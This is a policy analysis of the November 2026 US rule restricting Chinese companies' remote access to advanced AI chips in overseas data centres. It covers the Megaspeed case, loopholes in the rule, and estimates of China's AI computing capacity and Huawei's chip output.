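A company in Hangzhou can use all the controlled chips in a Malaysian data centre without possessing any of them. It rents time on the chips, sends its data and software to the data centre over the internet, and downloads the trained model. An inspector would still find every chip at the location listed in the export records. Until November 2026, US export law mostly did not restrict such arrangements.

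### Why renting a chip was not an export

A customer who rents a chip through the cloud receives only the results of its calculations, not the goods, software or technology that BIS regulates. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the legal position to January 2009, when BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a cloud did not fall under its regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without an export taking place, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

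When BIS gave this advice, a customer could usually buy the same processors that it rented. The chip controls of October 2022 changed that. Alibaba could no longer import an H100, but it could rent thousands in another country. From October 2023 its Singapore subsidiary also needed a licence to buy them, but it could still rent them from an unrelated Singaporean company that had bought them legally.

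### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Officials would have learned who was renting chips, but customers would not have needed a licence. The proposal relied on emergency powers against cyberattacks. It covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so a Malaysian company renting out its own H100s would not have had to report its customers. The department had not finished the rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

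In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule, it also issued guidance applying its existing end-use controls to chips used to train AI models. An exporter might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if the exporter knew that the chips would train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who supported such training might also need a licence. But a cloud company renting chips to Alibaba would rarely know of a military purpose, even if one existed, and the guidance did not cover most commercial training.

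The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" export restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. The House has passed the bill. If it became law, BIS could require a licence for the rental without having to identify an export. Neither this bill nor the remote-access requirement in the December defence bill had become law by 9 December.

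### Chinese companies in Southeast Asian data centres

In a typical rental, one company owns the building, a cloud company owns the chips inside, and a Chinese customer rents the use of them. As long as the cloud company had no Chinese parent, it could generally import the chips legally. The customer's engineers could then use them from Beijing or Shanghai. Large sets of training data are slow to send over the internet, so some customers carried them in person. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

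Malaysia has become the region's main centre for this business. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters report. By November 2026 the government had approved 117 projects, of which 55 were operating. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of the year the government approved data-centre and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). That was more than a third of all the investment it approved.

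Much of this capacity serves American companies, or ordinary uses such as social media and online shopping. It is uncertain how much depends on Chinese AI companies. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new rules. He was speaking anonymously about future projects, and his estimate is weak evidence of how many chips Chinese companies were renting at the time.

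### Megaspeed

The best-known company in this business is Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer. According to ABC News, it supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect that it also diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Sending the chips there without a licence was a crime throughout this period, while renting them out was usually lawful.

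According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singapore police visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who used to lead it. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reported that both countries' investigations were still open on 24 November.

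Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its duties under US law extremely seriously. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that his government had not yet received evidence that any data-centre tenant had re-exported chips in violation of US rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said. Malaysia was, however, investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Even if the report is correct, the rental arrangement may have been legal under BIS's old advice.

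The sale would have been much harder to defend if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, because the chips would then have needed a licence from the start. BIS lists "7Road International" as another name for two of the Megaspeed companies, and 7Road is also the name of a Chinese video-game developer. An exporter should have asked whether the two were connected, though a shared name does not prove who owned Megaspeed when it bought the chips.

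BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, but did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The seven companies now need a licence for every item subject to US export controls, and BIS will presume that it should refuse each application.

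Seventeen months had passed since Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia's list applied only to Nvidia, so other suppliers had no public warning from the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict the sales. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, BIS's delay had little to do with a shortage of inspectors.

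Nvidia's own checks have also come under scrutiny. Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November after questions about his ties to Alice Huang. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites press reports that she helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies. The resignation does not show that Nvidia broke export law. But BIS relies on sellers to question suspicious customers, and their staff may find that difficult when a customer has close ties to their chief executive.

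The Entity List does not disable chips that Megaspeed already has. The Malaysian government may be able to do more to restrict their use, because the chips need a building and electricity. Its investment agency is advising every data-centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. BIS listed one of the seven, PT Megaspeed International, under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry found no such company there, and Tan identifies it as an Indonesian subsidiary. BIS had to name the subsidiaries one by one because its rule on affiliates of listed companies is still suspended, so a new Megaspeed subsidiary would not be on the list until BIS found and added it.

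### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the remote-access rule a week before it listed Megaspeed. The interim final rule took effect on publication, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), said he had never seen another BIS rule that BIS had not written.

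The new section 744.24 of the export regulations controls the chips in the data centre rather than the rental contract. For example, a cloud company in Japan might order 2,000 H100s and plan to rent 1,000 of them to ByteDance. A seller that knows of the plan now needs a licence to deliver the chips. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

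The rule classifies cloud customers by where their company is headquartered, as the chip list does for buyers, regardless of where the data centre or the customer's engineers are. ByteDance's Singapore office therefore counts as Chinese, while an American bank's Singapore office does not, even if some of its staff log in from Shanghai. The rule also covers indirect access and computing done "for" a Chinese company, so ByteDance could not avoid it by hiring a Singaporean contractor to rent the chips and train a model.

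A licence is required when a data centre supplies such companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, which BIS calls a significant quantity. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between two buildings that work as one. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together if they share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them. An operator with many small Chinese customers also has reason to count them together, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others.

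A data centre can take on a Chinese customer years after it bought its chips. BIS covers this by defining a transfer to include a change in an item's end use within a foreign country. If a Johor operator that has been serving Malaysian banks starts renting 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, the end use changes and the operator needs a licence, even if the chips stay on their racks and were bought second-hand. The rule also has no minimum share of American content, so it applies to a foreign-made server that contains a controlled chip.

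This reasoning is weaker for rentals that began before the rule, because their use has not changed since. BIS has given those data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". BIS is more clearly threatening their supply of new chips than declaring the existing rentals illegal. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS's claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier deployments are significant but contestable. An operator accused over an old rental could reply that BIS had advised since 2009 that such services were outside its regulations.

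BIS will review applications case by case, so the control is not an outright ban. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary would face a presumption of denial if it applied to own Nvidia's newest chips, but a data centre applying to rent it the same chips would not. An American cloud company in Johor is exempt from the separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, but still needs a licence to serve Alibaba above the threshold.

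The exemption for commercial recommender systems lets Chinese online shops and video services rent unlimited computing power for those systems. It gives companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba a lawful reason to keep large numbers of advanced chips abroad.

### What 12 million TPP can do

One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equal to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

That is about 95 eight-chip servers, which would cost roughly $27 million at the price in the Earthmade indictment. For Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, the limit is around 333 chips.

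Dividing the threshold by 16 gives the speed at 16 bits, which is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. Training runs usually achieve well under half of a chip's theoretical speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40%, the total over 90 days is:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The table shows how long some well-known training runs would take at that rate. The DeepSeek figure comes from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. The research group Epoch AI estimated the figure for xAI's Grok 4.

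| Model | Year | Operations | Time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 4 months |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

The leading companies do not publish figures for their late-2026 models, but they have far more chips than in 2025 and have probably used even more computing power. A single rental just below the limit is therefore useless for training a frontier model from scratch, but it is enough to repeat the main training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. Training with 8-bit numbers could at best halve the times in the table. Each year, better algorithms will also let companies train more capable models within the same limit.

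The threshold is less restrictive for running models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, so 758 H100s could run 47 copies at once. Each copy can answer many users at the same time. A Chinese company could also use these chips to test new training methods or to generate training data for a model in China.

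### Ways around the rule

The simplest way to avoid the limit is to rent from several operators. Ten unconnected data centres could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company without a licence. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the 7,000 chips could together perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, more than half the number used to train Llama 3.1.

Training a single model this way would be hard, because the links between data centres are slow compared with those inside one. Researchers have developed training methods that exchange results less often, but a customer who used them would be making the ten sites work together, and BIS might then argue that the sites were linked. Yet the ten operators would not necessarily know about one another, and the licence requirement depends on what each of them knows. Serving users and running many small experiments don't need such links,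 so those jobs can be split across the sites with little loss of efficiency.

Shell customers are a more familiar problem. A Chinese company could rent through a Singaporean start-up whose owners hide the connection, and the cloud operator's usual customer screening might miss the link. A shell company that rents chips is easier to replace than one that buys them, because the new one needs only an account and a way to pay. But unlike a dealer who sells a server once, the operator sees the customer's payments, support requests and network traffic for as long as the rental lasts.

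The control also leaves out chips that are not on the chip list, such as Nvidia's H20, which is below the list's thresholds. A Chinese company that wanted to run models could apparently rent any number of H20s from a Malaysian data centre without a licence under section 744.24. Foreign-made chips are a smaller gap for now, because the foreign direct product rule covers almost all advanced ones. A data centre that ignored BIS's warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips would still have to persuade Huawei to sell it chips that Chinese customers also want.

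A Chinese company might also rent chips in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the rule for "overseas data centers", and it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Virginia. The guidance of May 2025 could still apply if an American provider knew of a military purpose, but it does not limit ordinary commercial training. The Remote Access Security Act could cover such rentals, because it would let BIS regulate remote access directly. US investigators can at least get to American data centres easily.

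The recommender exemption relies on customers to be honest about how they use the chips. A company could rent 5,000 H100s to recommend videos to its users and also use them to train a language model at night. The operator might notice a change in power use or network traffic, but this difference is getting harder to detect because recommender systems increasingly use the same kinds of neural network as language models. BIS could have limited the exemption to weaker chips, or to a share of the customer's computing power based on its number of users. Without such a limit, the largest Chinese internet companies can make the most believable false declarations, because they already run enormous recommender systems.

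Finally, a Chinese company can benefit from American chips without renting any. It can download open-weight models, whose developers publish their weights, or pay to use a finished model over the internet. It can also train its own model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Some American AI companies refuse Chinese customers as a matter of company policy, but customers can hide who they are. The November rule also repealed the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights. Using a finished model is a poor substitute for computing power, because the Chinese company cannot change how someone else's hosted model works, and distillation needs chips.

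### A ban or monitored access

The case for allowing some rentals is that access to a rented chip can be withdrawn. An operator in Johor can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas a chip sold to a buyer in Hangzhou will work for years whatever the US government later decides. Operators also already record how many chips each customer uses, for billing. A government could let Chinese companies rent up to an agreed amount, receive regular reports and stop the service if a customer turned out to be working for the Chinese military. If it banned all rentals, some of the same customers would go to smugglers or shell companies, and officials would see much less of what they were doing.

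The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has already used parts of this approach. In 2024 it opened its validated end-user programme to trusted foreign data centres (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*). The conditions for selling H200s to China include "rigorous" customer screening to stop banned parties from getting remote access (Federal Register, 2026). Case-by-case review lets BIS attach similar conditions to rentals abroad.

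But cutting off access is less effective against training a model than against running one. Once a customer has downloaded a trained model, the operator cannot take it back. Training software also saves the unfinished model at regular intervals, so a customer who downloads these copies can continue elsewhere after losing access on day 60 of a 90-day run. Officials would therefore have to discover a military purpose during training, when none may exist yet. A company could train a general language model for its shopping app, and an intelligence agency could use the same model a year later, but the training records would look no different.

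Monitoring also has commercial and technical limits. Customers pay for privacy and often encrypt their data, and an operator that inspected their work would lose business. Counting the chips a customer rents is much less intrusive, but it does not show what a model is for. Operators earn money from every chip they rent out, so BIS would need its own auditors to check their reports.

Monitored access is therefore easiest to defend for running models and for training below a strict limit. It is much harder to defend for a frontier training run, because the Chinese customer keeps the resulting model. Anyone who wants to preserve an American lead can also object that a monitored commercial laboratory is still a competitor. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, takes that view. He supported the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China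 Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". BIS could still approve rentals of those chips under the rule. How strict the rule is in practice depends on how BIS decides the first applications, which existing operators had three months to submit.

### Cloud companies and host countries

Cloud companies want to know which customers they can keep. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese companies from the rest, and suggests that the industry comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. A large company that moves work automatically between data centres may have its whole network counted as one site. Smaller operators have less legal help. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance and support for companies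 dealing with the licensing rules.

The rule is already affecting finance. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that funders were still in the market but had become more selective, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. Lenders can therefore partly enforce the rule before BIS has refused any licences. They may also avoid lawful projects, because a bank cannot easily tell a data centre for online shopping from one for AI training.

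Malaysia's government has chosen to cooperate. Johari said that operators should comply and that the new rules would give investors clear direction, though he planned to ask Washington how licensing would work for services to third parties. A week earlier he had said that Malaysia was considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law would give the United States a partner that can enter the buildings, which it now lacks. Malaysia has strong reasons to help, because American companies are its largest foreign investors and BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion. But China is also among its biggest investors, and a Malaysian minister would want to see the American evidence before shutting down a Chinese customer.

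### Beijing's response

China condemned the rule the day after its release. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said it went against understandings between the two governments. The commerce ministry accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

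The complaint about jurisdiction has some merit, since the rule can determine whether a Malaysian company may serve a Chinese one in Malaysia. The US government replies that it is setting conditions on American technology, which the Malaysian company is free not to buy. This argument is reasonable for future orders but less convincing for an operator that bought its chips in 2024, when BIS's published advice was that renting them out needed no licence.

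## How far the controls limit China's computing power

Chinese companies get computing power by importing chips legally, smuggling them in, renting them abroad and buying chips designed in China. Nobody has published reliable totals, so researchers estimate China's shortage from sales figures, indictments and customs records, with a good deal of guesswork.

Estimates of China's computing power usually count chips in H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing each chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers by the H100's. This roughly equals the chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by 15,832, so an H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.3. The unit leaves out memory speed and software, so it is a better guide to training than to serving users, and it overstates the usefulness of chips that have high rated speeds but are hard to program.

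### Four sources of computing power

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (spring 2026), Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip available to Chinese companies. The table gives his results, with a higher estimate of smuggling from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Source, to about the end of 2025 | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
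|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Smuggled chips (ChinaTalk) | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Press reports and a simulation |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Indictments, press reports and a simulation |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data centres and a simulation |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and analysts' counts |
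| All four, with ChinaTalk's smuggling figure | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, but those chips are so slow that they add up to only 224,000 H100e. The A800 and H800 added another 155,000 H100e, a third of the legal total, in the year before BIS corrected its first thresholds.

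Huawei-designed chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power from Chinese chips. Many of them contain processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so part of the total counted as domestic is foreign supply that got through gaps in the controls.

Rented capacity is the least certain. Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing at random many times from a range of plausible values for each unknown and looking at the spread of totals. The biggest unknown was a cluster in Johor linked to ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. At the upper bound, Chinese companies would be renting more than half of the 16 million H100e that the main American cloud companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic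 rent from the same companies, so the actual figure is probably much nearer the lower bound.

Zakaria doubts that Chinese laboratories can use rented chips for large training runs, because of communication delays. A reader disputes this in a comment under his article and seems to be right. The heavy data traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre, and Chinese engineers have already carried training data to Malaysia on hard drives. China's own rules against sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

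The November 2026 rule puts this source of computing power at risk. To keep the equivalent of a million H100s without licences, Chinese companies would need about 1,350 unconnected data centres, each renting out the maximum of 758 H100s.

### Estimates of smuggling

Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after BIS banned the H800 in October 2023. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee in 2025 that there was no public evidence of it before then, but that industry sources had described big operations by early 2024. In the summer of 2024, journalists at The Information interviewed people from eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

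Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Part of their evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who gave figures claimed an average stock of around 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same goods twice, and the center calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

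Epoch AI examined both the export and import sides of the trade. On the export side, it listed alleged cases worth about 280,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Two of them, the Super Micro-linked case and Megaspeed, account for 250,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the roughly 136,000 Nvidia chips the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia later catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

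Epoch then had to guess how much smuggling goes undetected, and this guess affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If 150,000 of the alleged 280,000 H100e reached China, and investigators and journalists catch a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 600,000. The total would be about 190,000 if they catch 80%, and 1.5 million if they catch 10%. Epoch based its central rate of 25% on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the rate for chips.

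For its estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by their likely sales. This gave 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both estimates use some of the same journalism.

Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal within China, so importers there have less reason to hide shipments than exporters in Malaysia do. At the prices in the Super Micro-linked case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, though some of the servers may have held ordinary processors.

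*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest recent figure for restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts. If this counts the power used by whole data centres, about twice what the chips alone draw, it equals roughly 1.1 million H100s, or 1.7 million H100 equivalents if all the chips were B200s. The figure probably includes some chips from 2026, so it does not contradict Epoch's range, but it suggests that the true number is in the upper half.

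### China's share of the world total

Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the time of Zakaria's count. The 2.8 million he counted as available to Chinese companies would be about 14% of that. Excluding the chips they rent outside China, the total is 1.8 million, or 9%. Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI similarly found that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States, about seven times as much.

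Some estimates are lower because they omit some chips or systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it excludes smuggled chips and chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their data on Chinese computing systems as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems.

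Two rough checks support a total near Zakaria's. In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese models need 2.8 million H100e for training and to serve users. He hadn't seen Zakaria's number, though he warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, about what an H100 does with 16-bit numbers. If the speech used that format, the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

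These totals are already out of date. New computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and Nvidia alone is expected to sell more in 2026 than all the leading designers had sold before. China's share therefore depends heavily on how much Huawei can make this year.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) projects that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap in chip numbers, because Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's projected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, its output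 would be only 6% of Nvidia's.

Other analysts start from different production figures and reach similar conclusions. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, deliberately assumes high output, with Huawei making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even so, the combined computing power of Huawei's chips would equal only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, falling to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Other American companies also supply AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s, more than twice the computing power Huawei will produce all year.

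TrendForce expected in August that Chinese designs would take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. That share is high mainly because few foreign chips are arriving, and it does not mean Chinese buyers have enough chips. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, they would add computing power equal to two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

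### Lithography, yield or memory

SMIC seems able to print enough processor dies for 2026 with its older machines, although the American Enterprise Institute study treats die printing as the most important of China's bottlenecks. Each Ascend 950 contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. If only one die in five works, Huawei needs about 76,000 wafers to make the 1.07 million chips in Epoch's forecast. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At that rate, Huawei's order would take five or six weeks. SMIC has other customers and may have less capacity than that, but even at a third of the rate it would need only four months.

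Low yields have affected the design of the chips. A simple model of random defects gives:

Yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × die area)

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, had two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a rate chosen here for illustration, 26% of those dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller dies in the 950. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies for this reason. The 950 is slower as a result. ChinaTalk counts a 910C as 0.77 H100 equivalents, while a 950 is worth about 0.5.

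High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit. Epoch AI matched each group of Huawei's 2026 chips to a likely source of memory:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM, probably from Changxin |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

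Only 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use HBM made in China. Half use no HBM, which makes them much slower at producing text, though they can still process a user's prompt efficiently. SemiAnalysis put the stockpile of foreign HBM at 13 million stacks, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month before the December 2024 controls took effect. At eight stacks per chip, the stockpile is enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch expects the last of it to go into chips in 2026.

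After that, Huawei's output depends on how fast Changxin can expand and how much HBM smugglers can bring in. Epoch expects that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times the domestic HBM supply, which would cost over $40 billion, would raise that share to 11%.

Lithography matters more later on. Epoch splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors, the amount of usable memory and the computing power that each company's chips pair with it:

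- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

For now, the supply of memory limits how many good chips Huawei can finish. As Changxin expands, Nvidia's lead in the number of chips shrinks, but its lead in performance per chip grows because its chips improve faster. The quality of Huawei's chips is limited by SMIC's lithography. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia is adopting, and SMIC cannot easily catch up without extreme ultraviolet machines. The forecast for 2028 relies on analysts' guesses about Changxin's factories, and those guesses could easily be off by a factor of two.

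### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power.

According to a leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors in July 2026, DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (Cunningham, 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). If the Huawei chips are Ascend 950s, they are equivalent to around 8,000 H100s, half the number Meta used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, so this is only part of its computing power.

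Larger companies have begun to report delays. Tencent said in November 2026 that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed the American controls.

Tencent's and Alibaba's statements about the chip shortage are more believable than a developer's because the two companies were giving their shareholders bad news, while a developer may find it convenient to blame chips for a weak model. The US may not have caused the whole shortage, since Beijing was holding back H200s that American officials had already licensed.

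### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In late November, Parekh put the American lead at three to six months and expected it to stretch to nine (*China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, 2026). Ahmed also gave nine months as the possible gap (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, 2026). Parekh's and Ahmed's figures are commentators' estimates, and part of the nine months is still a forecast.

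A lag of a few months looks small next to a sevenfold difference in computing power, and critics of the controls take it as a sign of failure. But a large difference in computing power can produce a short delay, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given result. If two laboratories know the same methods:

Lag in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

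*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would be 25 months behind at the slowest rate and seven months behind at the fastest. Chinese laboratories have also been good at finding efficiency gains themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them to process each token (a word fragment). Cunningham estimates that its main training run took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025.

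Distillation further shortens the lag because it gives a Chinese laboratory some of the benefit of the computing power that went into an American model. This helps the laboratory stay close behind but is less useful for getting ahead.

Much of the hardware behind the Chinese models was also American. Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute* found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. A chip bought in 2023 is still useful in 2026. Chinese law even encouraged stockpiling. The Congressional Research Service notes that antitrust terms from 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its graphics processors. A control can therefore take years to have an effect.

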